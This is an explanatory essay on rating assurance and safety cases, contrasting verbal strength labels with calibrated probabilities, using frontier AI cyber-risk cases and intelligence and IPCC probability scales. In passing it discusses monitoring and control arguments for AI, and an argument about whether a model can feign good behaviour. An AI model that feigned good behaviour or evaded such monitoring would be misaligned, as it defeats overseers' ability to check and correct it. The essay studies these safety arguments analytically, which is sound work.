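# Strength labels and calibrated probabilities in assurance cases

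## Assurance cases, strength labels and probabilities

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a given use. The property is usually safety, in which case engineers call the document a safety case. An assessor has to judge how well the argument supports its conclusion, and can express that judgment as a probability or as a strength label, which is a word from a short ordered list such as weak, moderate and strong. The judgment informs a decision, such as whether a railway may open or a company may release an AI model.

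Safety cases originated in Britain. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date their formal introduction to 1965, in the nuclear industry. Graydon and Holloway, in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), recount that a government committee found in the 1970s that detailed safety rules had not made workplaces safe. Firms complied without thinking, and many rules were out of date before they took effect or soon after. The safety case made the operator responsible for finding the hazards, choosing the controls and arguing that the controls are adequate. Offshore oil and gas, railways, defence and car-making adopted the method later. Interest in using it for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) dates largely from 2024.

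### A small example

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) outlines a safety case for one kind of harm, cyberattacks. Its top claim, or final conclusion, is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that the model would not make people who carry out conventional attacks more capable, even with every safeguard switched off. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks.

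The evidence on conventional attacks comes from tests. The developer starts with the easiest routes to harm, such as a non-expert using the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. It then tests the model on exercises meant to represent that work, such as capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver has to break into a practice system. A low score supports the subclaim only if the puzzles resemble real attacks. Goemans and colleagues state that assumption as a separate claim, beside the main argument, so that a reviewer can challenge it.

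Nobody can run such tests for unimagined attacks, so the evidence on novel attacks consists of plans to monitor the model and the wider threat after release, revise the case when something new turns up, and respond in time. Feakins and colleagues object that this subclaim rests directly on evidence, with no argument to explain why the evidence is enough. Writing the case down makes this gap easy to see. A monitoring plan gives reason to expect that the developer will notice a new kind of attack, but not enough reason to think that there is no risk of one.

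A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, a piece of evidence or a reasoning step might fail. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*, sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim, as when outside testers watch a novice take over a power company's network with the model's help. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, as when the test scores turn out to belong to an earlier version of the model. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between the evidence and the claim. If the test puzzles do not resemble real attacks, for example, the scores may be accurate and the claim may be true, but the scores give no reason to believe the claim.

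The developer normally writes the case. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggested in 2024 that each AI company build cases to fit its own technology and deployments. The readers are more varied. *Sufficient Assurance?* (Spriggs, 2019) is a guide for people who receive cases, including the customer who will own and run the system, the customer's regulator and the independent reviewer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that executives will make the decision at an AI company, and that some of them have little technical background.

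### Why a yes or a no is not available

All of these readers want to know whether the system is safe, but the argument cannot settle that outright. Goodenough and colleagues write the reasoning in an assurance case as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and the remaining letters are defeaters. The dots matter most, because nobody can ever complete the list of defeaters. Even if the system scores low on all the cyber puzzles, a test that nobody thought to run could still defeat the claim.

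Under the definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), a safety case has to argue that the system is safe enough. An author therefore can't avoid the difficulty by claiming only that the design follows a standard or that the team ran the best available tests. So the reviewer asks how well the safety claim is supported rather than whether the system is safe, and the answer comes in degrees. Without degrees, a defeater can only refute its target or leave it unchanged, which is how *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) characterises defeaters in purely qualitative methods. A reviewer who thinks the puzzles are a fair but imperfect stand-in for real attacks would then have no way to record that judgement.

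### Labels and probabilities

People usually express degrees of confidence in words. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1958 account of everyday argument shaped much of the writing on assurance cases, observed that people qualify their conclusions with "presumably" or "possibly". Safety engineers do something similar when they colour the evidence in a diagram red, amber or green, and some writers on AI safety arguments have defined the labels "weak", "moderate" and "strong" for this purpose.

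A list of this sort forms an ordinal scale. Strong ranks above moderate and moderate above weak, but the distances between them are undefined, so adding or multiplying scores assigned to the labels isn't meaningful. Suppose a reviewer compares an argument that has one weak and one strong piece of evidence with an argument that has two moderate pieces. If the three labels score 1, 2 and 3, the arguments tie at 4 points each. Scores of 1, 2 and 10 keep the same order, but the mixed argument now scores higher, 11 to 4. With scores of 1, 9 and 10, it scores lower, 11 to 18. The labels give no reason to prefer any of these sets of scores, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice. Rules that use only the order avoid this problem, such as the rule that a conclusion takes the label of its weakest support.

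People average strength labels anyway. *Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025) describes a small programming language for rating assurance cases. One of its built-in functions assigns the numbers 0 to 6 to seven words, from "zero" to "certain". It averages the numbers for the labels it is given, rounds down and converts the result back into a word, so "med" and "very low" average to "low". The calculation has the merit of being open to inspection, but it assumes that every step on the scale is the same size.

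A probability here is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses an assessor's confidence that a claim is true. Doubt is one minus confidence. The probability is subjective because it measures a person's degree of belief. The cyber claim is either true or false, and there is no long run of identical deployments in which to count how often it holds. In betting terms, an assessor with confidence of 0.9 regards 90 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays a pound if the claim is true. Two competent people may look at the same evidence and assign different probabilities.

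Each assessor must still keep their own numbers consistent, and the rules for doing so make probabilities easy to combine. Suppose the top claim is true exactly when both cyber subclaims are true. An assessor who gives each subclaim 0.9 must then give the top claim a probability between 0.8 and 0.9, and exactly 0.81 if the subclaims are independent. Rating both subclaims "strong" places no comparable limit on how the assessor rates the top claim.

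A claim may also contain its own probability. A developer might claim that the chance of cyber misuse costing more than some stated sum is at most 1%, and an assessor might be 80% confident that the claim is right. Diemert and Weber warn that non-experts confuse confidence in a claim with the probability of harm, and read 0.93 confidence as a 0.07 probability that the system will fail.

### Calibration and discrimination

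Even if confidence is only a degree of belief, a record of confidence figures can be wrong, though a single figure seldom can. Barrett and colleagues compare the assessor to a weather forecaster. If 1 in 20 of the days for which she forecast sun were not sunny, and the past is a guide to the future, then 95% is the right confidence to have in her next forecast of sun.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the rated statements prove true. Suppose an assessor rates ten claims at 90% each. If nine prove true, the ratings match the record. The false one doesn't count against the assessor, because 90% allows for one failure in ten. If only six prove true, the assessor looks overconfident. But ten claims are weak evidence. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated assessor will see exactly nine of ten come true only 39% of the time. An assessor whose "90%"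 claims are really true 70% of the time will still get nine or ten right in about 15% of such batches.

A strength label can be checked for calibration only if it is defined as a probability range, such as 90% and above for "strong". Without that definition, if a reviewer calls ten claims strong and four of them fail, nobody can calculate the reviewer's error.

Well-calibrated probabilities can also be nearly useless. Suppose three raters assess 100 claims, of which 80 are true. Ann knows the overall rate and gives every claim a probability of 80%. Bill and Carla each look at the evidence and sort the claims into the same two groups of 50, a better-supported group with 48 true claims and a worse-supported group with 32. Bill's probabilities for the two groups differ from Carla's. The last column of the table gives each rater's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated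 probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better.

| Rater | Better-supported 50 (48 true) | Worse-supported 50 (32 true) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 80% | 80% | 0.160 |
| Bill | 96% | 64% | 0.134 |
| Carla | 80% | 40% | 0.176 |

Ann is calibrated, but a decision-maker learns nothing about any particular claim from her ratings. She lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher ratings to claims that prove true than to claims that prove false. Bill is calibrated and also discriminates. Carla discriminates exactly as well as Bill, but her numbers are too low, and her score is worse than Ann's. Carla's fault is easier to correct, because anyone who has the record can learn to read her 80% as 96% and her 40% as 64%, while no correction can add information to Ann's ratings. Carla could have written "strong" and "weak" and separated the claims just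 as well. A record of outcomes can show whether such labels discriminate before anybody attaches a number to them.

### The dispute over numbers

Barrett and colleagues give practical reasons for wanting a probability. It could help a developer decide when it has done enough assurance work and compare arguments with different structures. An outsider can score the probability later, as with the three raters.

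For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), Diemert, Shortt and Weber interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. Thirteen took a negative view of numerical methods and one took a positive view. One imagined telling a regulator that the team was 86% confident that a system would do no harm, and then having to prove the 86%. Some feared that managers, who rightly trust numbers elsewhere in engineering, would also trust a baseless confidence figure, which would be worse than having none. Nine complained that different assessors reach different results, a complaint that covered verbal as well as numerical methods. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and only two had used a numerical method on a real system. One of them was the person with the positive view, and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are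 therefore good evidence of why engineers avoid numerical methods, but they reveal little about what happens when engineers use them.

False precision is a serious concern for AI. Goemans and colleagues deliberately left their threshold at "unacceptable" risk, without a figure, because linking test scores to a numerical threshold would suggest a rigour that the field did not have. They concede that this wording leaves significant room for interpretation. Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve proposals for calculating confidence and found little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results in practice. Diemert and Weber ask why 0.93 should be acceptable and 0.92 not. This is a fair question, but it applies to labels too, because the border between moderate and strong also has to lie somewhere, even if the label doesn't show where.

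A strength label can hide a disagreement. Two reviewers can both write "strong" when one means about 80% and the other about 99%, so the first has about twenty times as much doubt as the second.

Some researchers combine qualitative assessment with numbers. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argued that no single measurement can capture confidence, and asked assessors to consider the positive argument, the challenges to it and the remaining doubts. They still allowed for probabilities, primarily for less critical systems, and presented a new method for calculating them in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025). Diemert and Weber keep the verbal labels but assign them ranges with soft edges. In their illustration, confidence from 0.6 to 0.8 counts fully as "high", and confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.8 and 0.9 counts partly.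 The ranges show readers what each label covers, though some may not expect 0.91 to fall outside "high".

A reviewer who writes "strong" or "0.9" may be rating how likely a claim is to be true or how justified someone is in believing it, and the label or number alone does not show which. Goodenough and colleagues considered both meanings of confidence and chose justification, which they measure by the reasons for doubt that someone has found and removed.

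## Deciding what a rating measures

"Strong" can mean that a claim is probable, that the evidence heavily favours it, that harm is unlikely, or that the argument is good enough to act on. These four are often true together, which is probably why one word is used for all of them, but in quite ordinary cases some are true and others are not.

Suppose a developer claims that the chance of its model contributing to a catastrophic cyberattack in the first year is at most 1%. Before seeing any tests, a reviewer is 90% confident that this is right, because earlier models caused no trouble. The model then scores low on a set of hacking puzzles. She thinks this result is only twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, since badly chosen puzzles would produce low scores either way. Her odds on the claim double from 9:1 to 18:1, which raises her confidence from 90% to about 95%. The evidence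 is weak even though her confidence is high, because she was already nearly as confident before the test. The claim is also too weak to support deployment if the company's acceptance threshold, the highest probability of harm at which it will deploy, is 0.1%, because the risk could be ten times that even if the claim is true.

Another reviewer initially gives the claim a 2% chance of being true. He then sees evidence that is 50 times more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. This evidence is strong, but it raises his confidence only to about 50%.

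Both reviewers multiplied the odds before the evidence by the likelihood ratio to get the odds after it. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that a high probability after the evidence may only reflect a high probability before it, so they ask assessors to measure separately what the evidence contributed. One of their measures is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which they trace to Good and Turing's codebreaking work in the Second World War. In their 2025 method, Bloomfield and Rushby use a measure of this kind to help decide whether the evidence discriminates between the claim and its opposite, and then carry the assessor's confidence in the claim up through the argument.

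| Meaning of "strong" | What the reviewer rates | What can change the rating while the evidence stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability of harm | The deployment | Its scale and length |
| High confidence | The claim | The reviewer's confidence beforehand |
| Large likelihood ratio | The evidence | Other evidence that the reviewer has already counted |
| Sufficiency | The argument, for one decision | The reviewer's starting estimate and the acceptance threshold |

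Careful writers also mix these meanings. Barrett and colleagues adopt the definition of confidence as degree of belief in the top claim, but then explain that a confidence of 0 means a probability of 0 that the argument adequately supports the claim. These are different, because a reviewer who thinks the argument worthless may still believe the claim on other grounds, while zero belief in the claim means certainty that it is false.

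### Labels that measure sufficiency

In March 2024 Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, defined the three labels for arguments about advanced AI. They were concerned with catastrophes, meaning devastation on the scale of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A safety case, on their definition, argues that the probability of a catastrophe during a stated period of deployment is below an acceptable threshold, and they offer 0.1% as an example. They describe sixteen kinds of argument that a developer might use and rate the "maximum strength" of each:

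- A strong argument could bring the risk below the acceptable level without needing any other argument.
- A moderate argument could do so in combination with others of similar strength.
- A weak argument only supplements stronger ones.

These are definitions of sufficiency. In the same work's opening summary, maximum strength is instead how much confidence the argument could give evaluators that the systems are safe. The full definition begins with the remark that some arguments provide much stronger evidence than others. A reader could therefore take the label as a rating of confidence, evidence or sufficiency.

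There is a good case for rating sufficiency. The person who has to approve a deployment wants to know whether the argument is enough, and a likelihood ratio doesn't show that. Engineers in other fields also demand more when the stakes are higher. Bloomfield and Rushby write in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that the confidence needed for critical systems and for everyday ones differs by orders of magnitude. Under the aircraft software standard they describe, the three most critical levels call for both high-level and low-level requirements, but the next level down calls for only the high-level ones, so the same documents can be enough for one piece of software and too little for another.

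The drawback is that sufficiency isn't a property of the argument alone.

### How the label depends on the prior and the threshold

Clymer and colleagues define their labels by the reviewer's estimate of the risk after considering the argument. They do not specify the prior, which is the reviewer's probability of catastrophe before considering it. If the claim is that no catastrophe will happen during the deployment, doubt about the claim equals the probability of catastrophe.

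A reviewer with a 10% prior on a catastrophe starts from odds of 1 to 9. The 0.1% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 999, so the evidence must divide the reviewer's odds by 999/9, a likelihood ratio of 111. A reviewer with a 1% prior starts from odds of 1 to 99 and needs a likelihood ratio of only 999/99, or about 10.

Both reviewers now receive an argument with a likelihood ratio of 20. It lowers the second reviewer's estimate of the risk from 1% to about 0.05%, which is under the threshold, so she has to label it strong. It lowers the first reviewer's estimate from 10% to about 0.55%, which is more than five times the threshold. A second, independent argument with the same ratio raises the combined ratio to 400 and lowers his estimate to about 0.03%. He has to label each of the two arguments moderate. The reviewers label the first argument differently even though they agree about what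 the evidence shows and have both applied the definitions correctly.

Changing the threshold has the same effect. Each cell in the table gives the likelihood ratio a reviewer needs, followed by the number of independent arguments, with a likelihood ratio of 20 each, that would supply it.

| Prior probability of catastrophe | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.1% | Threshold 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99 (two) | 999 (three) | 9,999 (four) |
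| 10% | 11 (one) | 111 (two) | 1,111 (three) |
| 1% | 1 (none) | 10 (one) | 101 (two) |

Clymer and colleagues recommend lower thresholds for worse outcomes, with a much stricter standard for total human disempowerment than for an accident that kills a hundred people. An argument that bears equally on both harms could then be strong against the accident and moderate against disempowerment, so a single rating per argument cannot be right for every harm on the list.

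The border between moderate and weak is even less definite, because the definition of "moderate" doesn't limit how many similar arguments a developer may combine. Seven independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of only 2, have a combined ratio of 128, which would bring the first reviewer's estimate below 0.1%. Whether he rates one such argument moderate or weak therefore depends on how many more like it he thinks anyone could find. Seven truly independent arguments about one AI model would be remarkable, so "weak" is the sensible rating, but the reviewer has to judge that for himself because the definition doesn't set a number.

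If the reviewer records the likelihood ratio, the prior and the threshold, a reader with a different prior can redo the calculation. For example, the reviewer could write "Likelihood ratio about 20; enough from a prior of 1% against a threshold of 0.1%." Some fields define strength words as ranges of likelihood ratios, so the label doesn't depend on the prior or the threshold. A likelihood ratio is still a judgment, and it shrinks if the reviewer has already counted similar evidence. But people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still debate the strength of the evidence separately.

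### When the argument itself may be wrong

A likelihood ratio of 1,000 seems more than enough for either reviewer, but it may be open to an undercutting defeater, such as a poor match between the hacking puzzles and real attacks.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out what this does to estimates of very small risks. Their examples were scientific reports on dangers such as asteroid impacts and particle colliders. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion has really given the chance on condition that its own argument is sound. The reader wants the unconditional chance, which is

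total risk = P(argument sound) × risk if sound + P(argument unsound) × risk if unsound.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, and a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is one in a thousand. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility of a mistake in the argument, so lowering the one-in-a-billion figure would hardly change the total.

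The same formula sets a minimum for confidence in an AI safety argument. Suppose the risk threshold is 0.1% and the risk would be 10% if the argument were unsound. If a sound argument leaves no risk, the total risk is 10% of the probability that the argument is unsound. That probability can be at most 1% for the total to stay within the threshold, so the reviewer has to be at least 99% confident that the argument is sound. If a sound argument leaves some risk, she has to be more confident than that.

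| Risk if the argument is unsound | Confidence needed if a sound argument leaves no risk | Confidence needed if it leaves 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 94.7% |
| 10% | 99% | 99.5% |
| 50% | 99.8% | 99.9% |

If the argument fails, a natural estimate of the risk is the prior, since a reviewer who rejects the argument is roughly back where she began. (Her estimate may be higher if the flaw she found suggests that the developer is careless or hiding something.) Doubt about the argument's soundness therefore limits how far the evidence can lower the risk. If her prior is 10% and she is 95% confident that the puzzles resemble real attacks, her final risk cannot fall below 5% of 10%, or 0.5%. Moving from 10% to 0.5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 22, and even a perfect test result can't give her more than that, so the argument cannot be strong on its own. Evidence that the puzzles resemble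 real attacks would raise this limit, but more puzzles of the same kind would not.

Retractions of biomedical papers, where Ord and colleagues looked for a base rate, give a rough idea of whether 99% is a realistic demand. The raw rate was about 6 in 100,000, but the estimated rate was between 0.1% and 1% in one statistical model of what would happen if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a lower bound on serious flaws, because many flawed papers are never retracted. Biomedical papers are a distant comparison for safety cases, and the developer who writes a safety case has a commercial interest in its conclusion. Even so, allowing a 1% chance of unsoundness would require serious flaws to be about as rare in safety cases as retractable flaws are in published papers under the model's upper estimate. Barrett and colleagues found even 95% demanding,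 because reaching it in a fragment of the cyber case with only seven parts required 99.3% confidence in every part.

Ord and colleagues separate an argument into the background theory, the model that applies it to the problem, and the calculations, any of which can be wrong. The probability that the argument is sound is the probability that the theory is adequate, times the probability that the model is adequate given the theory, times the probability that the calculations are correct. In the cyber case, the theory might be that performance in a practice environment indicates ability outside it, the model might be the choice of particular puzzles to represent particular attacks, and the calculation would be the scoring. The scoring is the easiest part to check, but it should still be checked. Ord and colleagues put hospital dosing errors at 1–2% of administrations, even though such errors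 can kill, and they think one mistake per thousand simple calculations is a reasonable estimate for risk work.

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, a 2026 proposal, builds this kind of doubt into the argument. It attaches an explicit warrant to each inference step so that assessors can justify the step's validity and state their confidence in it, which the proposal calls second-order confidence. A reviewer can then see which step is in doubt. However, no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Ord and colleagues note that this would take a further argument at a higher level, so someone outside the case still has to judge the whole.

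There are two objections to the formula. The first is that uncertainty about an argument could lower the risk as easily as raise it. This is true for middling estimates, but when the stated risk is close to zero, almost any alternative figure is higher. The second is that some chance of error always remains, so no argument could ever be good enough. Ord and colleagues reply that adding a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all the arguments fail. If two independent arguments would each rule out the catastrophe, and each is 90% likely to be sound, the chance that both are unsound is 1%, so together they meet the 99% requirement. If both depend on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that both are unsound is at least 5%, and the risk is at least 0.5%.

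Aircraft certification shows the same link between confidence and harm, with far smaller numbers. A catastrophic failure must be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that demonstrating this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years, because a system that has run for some number of hours without failing has only about an even chance of running for as many again. Engineers therefore start with confidence that the software contains no critical faults. At 95% confidence, there is a 5% chance that it contains faults that could cause a failure. Given this initial confidence, engineers can expect about ten times as many failure-free hours as they have already seen in testing. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) mentions the name "probability of perfection" for this kind of confidence. Engineers must combine it with the failure record to get a probability of harm.

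The initial confidence comes from knowing in detail how the software works, and AI developers lack that knowledge. Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that a model is hard to verify because its learned behaviour is poorly understood, and that its hazards are hard to list because it has such a wide range of possible uses. Someone reviewing an AI system who writes "95% confident" may have much less knowledge to support that number than an aircraft engineer who writes the same.

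### The labels in use

Clymer and colleagues rate each argument on practicality, maximum strength and scalability, using the same words for all three. Practicality is strong if a leading AI company could do the remaining work within a year, without fundamental research. Scalability is strong if the argument would still apply to AI systems that are collectively superhuman, and moderate if it would apply to systems that can automate at least half of the cognitive work in a major economy. A strong practicality rating is therefore about how long the research would take, while a strong scalability rating is about how capable the AI can become before the argument stops working.

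The ratings also interact in ways that a summary chart doesn't show. Scalability marks the most capable systems for which an argument keeps at least moderate strength (or its maximum, if that is lower), so it also depends on the prior and threshold. Practicality and maximum strength may describe different versions of an argument. Monitoring, in which one AI model watches the inputs and outputs of another, rates strong on both. It rates strong on practicality because a *moderately* strong monitoring argument needs no new research, while its maximum strength rating describes the best that monitoring could achieve. A reader who combines the two ratings could easily conclude that a company can have a strong monitoring argument within a year.

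Several arguments carry one rating in the heading and another in the discussion beneath it.

| Argument | Dimension | Heading | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Practicality | Strong | Moderate to strong |
| Isolating the AI system | Scalability | Weak | Moderate |
| Reading the model's internal reasoning | Practicality | Weak | Weak to moderate |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | Practicality | Moderate | Moderate to strong |
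| Removing dangerous knowledge | Maximum strength | Moderate | Weak to moderate |
| Showing that the model lacks the abilities needed to feign good behaviour | Scalability | Weak | Weak to moderate |

Most of these differences are half a step, and some may be simple slips. The isolation rating is probably a slip, because the reason given for "moderate" is that isolated systems cannot automate half of cognitive work, which makes the argument weak by the definitions. The mismatch for capability evaluations matters more. Developers can build and run the tests now, which supports "strong". The lower figure reflects uncertainty about whether training a model on worked examples of a task reliably brings out whatever ability it has. If it doesn't, a low score might mean only that the testers failed to bring the ability out. The remaining research therefore concerns whether the argument is sound,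 so a reviewer who needs 99% confidence in soundness cannot treat it as only a question of timing.

### Capability findings and arguments from inability

Capability evaluations support what Clymer and colleagues call an inability argument, an argument that the AI system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In 2024 they thought the evidence strongly favoured this conclusion for existing systems, which seemed unable to develop bioweapons on their own or to earn money and copy themselves across the internet. They gave such evaluations the highest rating for maximum strength because a developer can show a wide margin of safety, citing GPT-2, an early language model far too limited to be dangerous. They rated scalability weak because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

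In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability, the level above High in the company's framework. A developer that concludes this can hardly argue, as the 2024 cyber template does, that its model would give attackers no extra help even with all safeguards off. The designation is a rebutting defeater for that subclaim. Capability is also easier to prove than inability, because a demonstration establishes it, whereas a failed test always leaves open the possibility that better prompting or training would have succeeded.

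The finding is specific to one kind of harm and one model, so it does not affect arguments about biological weapons or smaller models. It also does not show that a deployment would be unacceptable, because the developer can still argue that its controls prevent misuse. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to shift from inability arguments to control arguments as their systems improved. "Strong" remains a defensible rating for the most that capability evaluations can show about a weak enough model, but it would badly mislead if applied to Astra and cyberattacks.

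The capability also changes how good the replacement argument has to be. A limited model may be unable to do much damage even if its safety argument is unsound, but a highly capable model can do more if its controls fail. If that raises the risk under a failed argument from 1% to 10%, the minimum confidence needed to stay within a 0.1% threshold rises from 90% to 99%.

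## Giving labels fixed ranges: the IPCC, intelligence agencies and safety integrity levels

A reviewer who needs 99% confidence in an argument can rely on the label "strong" only if everyone agrees that it means at least 99%. Intelligence analysts, climate scientists and safety engineers have tried to fix the meanings of their labels by giving each one a numerical range. The intelligence and climate scales work best for probabilities well away from 0 and 1, which makes them hard to use for small risks of catastrophe.

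### Kent's chart and its successors

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent (1964), in *Words of Estimative Probability*, described how people read different odds into the same phrase when it has no agreed range. In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

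Kent and his colleague Max Foster drew up a chart to prevent this. They first listed eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but saw that the distinctions were finer than their evidence could justify and that readers would miss them anyway. They started again from the numbers and kept five steps.

| Kent's term | Probability | Implied range |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
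| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The chart has no word for 15%, or for anything between impossibility and 2%. It was only approximate, and Kent's own notes differ from it. In them he equates "unlikely", a synonym for "probably not", with about one chance in four, and uses "almost certain" that something will not happen when there is a 5% chance or less that it will. He kept "possible" for things that are neither certain nor impossible but whose odds nobody can estimate, and he banned adjectives in front of it. An analyst who has no basis for a number can then admit it by writing "possible" instead of "about even", which would look like an estimate of 50%.

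Others in intelligence used the same words differently. Photo-interpreters called a building a "possible" missile site if that was a reasonable reading of the picture and more likely than the alternatives. Kent would have called this "probable". Their "probable" matched his "almost certain". A label therefore needs its scale printed beside it, even when writer and reader work in the same field.

Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted his definitions. They thought that language could convey only a general sense of likelihood and that the definitions gave it a bogus precision. According to the CIA's introduction to Kent's essay, his attempt to quantify judgments "did not prevail". More than forty years later, the 2007 American estimate on Iran, which cyberwar.nl (2012) reproduces, explained only that "probably", "likely", "very likely" and "almost certainly" all indicated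 a greater than even chance.

Numerical ranges for probability terms eventually became official in intelligence analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets analytic standards for American agencies, has included a table of ranges since its 2015 revision. In Britain, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who oversees standards of analysis across government, issues a similar scale called the probability yardstick.

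| ICD 203 term | Range | PHIA term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
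| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95–100% |

The American ranges adjoin, so every probability from 1% to 99% has a word. However, a small change in an estimate near an edge can change the label (79% is "likely" and 81% is "very likely"), while a much larger change, from 56% to 79%, does not. The British ranges have gaps of five points between them, 30 points in all. The gaps prevent "unlikely" and "highly unlikely" from describing nearly the same probability, but an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to move it to 20% or 25% before she can use a word.

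Kent would have disliked "realistic possibility" because it puts an adjective in front of "possibility", a word he reserved. He also listed "highly probable" as a synonym for "almost certain", but ICD 203 puts it one step lower.

### Keeping likelihood and confidence apart

American analysts also rate their confidence in a judgment as low, moderate or high. Confidence here means the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgment, whereas in assurance work it means the assessor's probability that a claim is true. ICD 203 forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can easily confuse the two.

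"We have low confidence that the safeguards are very likely to hold" can be misread as saying that the safeguards will probably fail. The intended meaning is that they will probably hold, although the evidence is thin. Two sentences make this clearer: "The safeguards are very likely to hold. Our confidence in this judgment is low, because we have tested them against only one team of attackers." Kent had noticed a milder form of the problem in the phrase "we believe it likely". On his chart, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so a reader who multiplied them would get 56%, which the writer almost never intended.

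A probability already expresses uncertainty, but an assessor can still have more or less confidence in it, and that confidence affects how far new evidence would move it. Suppose two assessors both put the chance that the safeguards will hold at 90%, and both think there is a five in six chance that the safeguards will pass a new test. The first has years of records, so a pass would raise her figure only to 91% and a failure would lower it only to 85%. The second has almost no evidence, so a pass would raise his figure to 98% and a failure would lower it to 50%. Both are consistent, because in each case the two possible revised figures, weighted by their chances, average 90%. The two assessments support the same choice if the decision has to be made today, but if it can wait, the new test is much more useful to the second assessor.

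### The IPCC's two scales

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, also has a scale for each purpose. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out this likelihood scale:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
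| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Authors may also use a few extra terms, such as "extremely likely" for 95–100%. The edges of the ranges are deliberately fuzzy, and they have to be, because an outcome with a 66% chance of happening has a 34% chance of not happening, which is just outside "unlikely".

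Most of these ranges are nested. Anything virtually certain is also very likely, and anything very likely is also likely. "Likely" therefore means a probability of at least about 66%, with no upper limit. If later evidence raises a finding from "likely" to "very likely", the earlier statement was still correct, whereas on the American scale a finding cannot be both. Nesting suits safety decisions based on a threshold, because they need a limit on only one side. But it makes understatement hard to detect. If 99% of an author's "likely" findings prove true, they still fit the range, though "virtually certain" would have told readers more.

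The second scale also describes the support for a finding, and runs from "very low" to "very high" confidence. Authors first rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and then rate the agreement as low, medium or high. Evidence is usually most robust when it comes from several consistent, independent lines of good work. Confidence increases with evidence and agreement, but there is no formula for combining them, and two teams may assign different confidence levels to the same pair of ratings.

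What authors may report depends on where a finding falls:

- With robust evidence and high agreement, they give a confidence level or a quantified likelihood.
- With only one of the two, they do the same if they can, and otherwise report the ratings themselves, for example "robust evidence, medium agreement".
- With limited evidence and low agreement, they report only those ratings.

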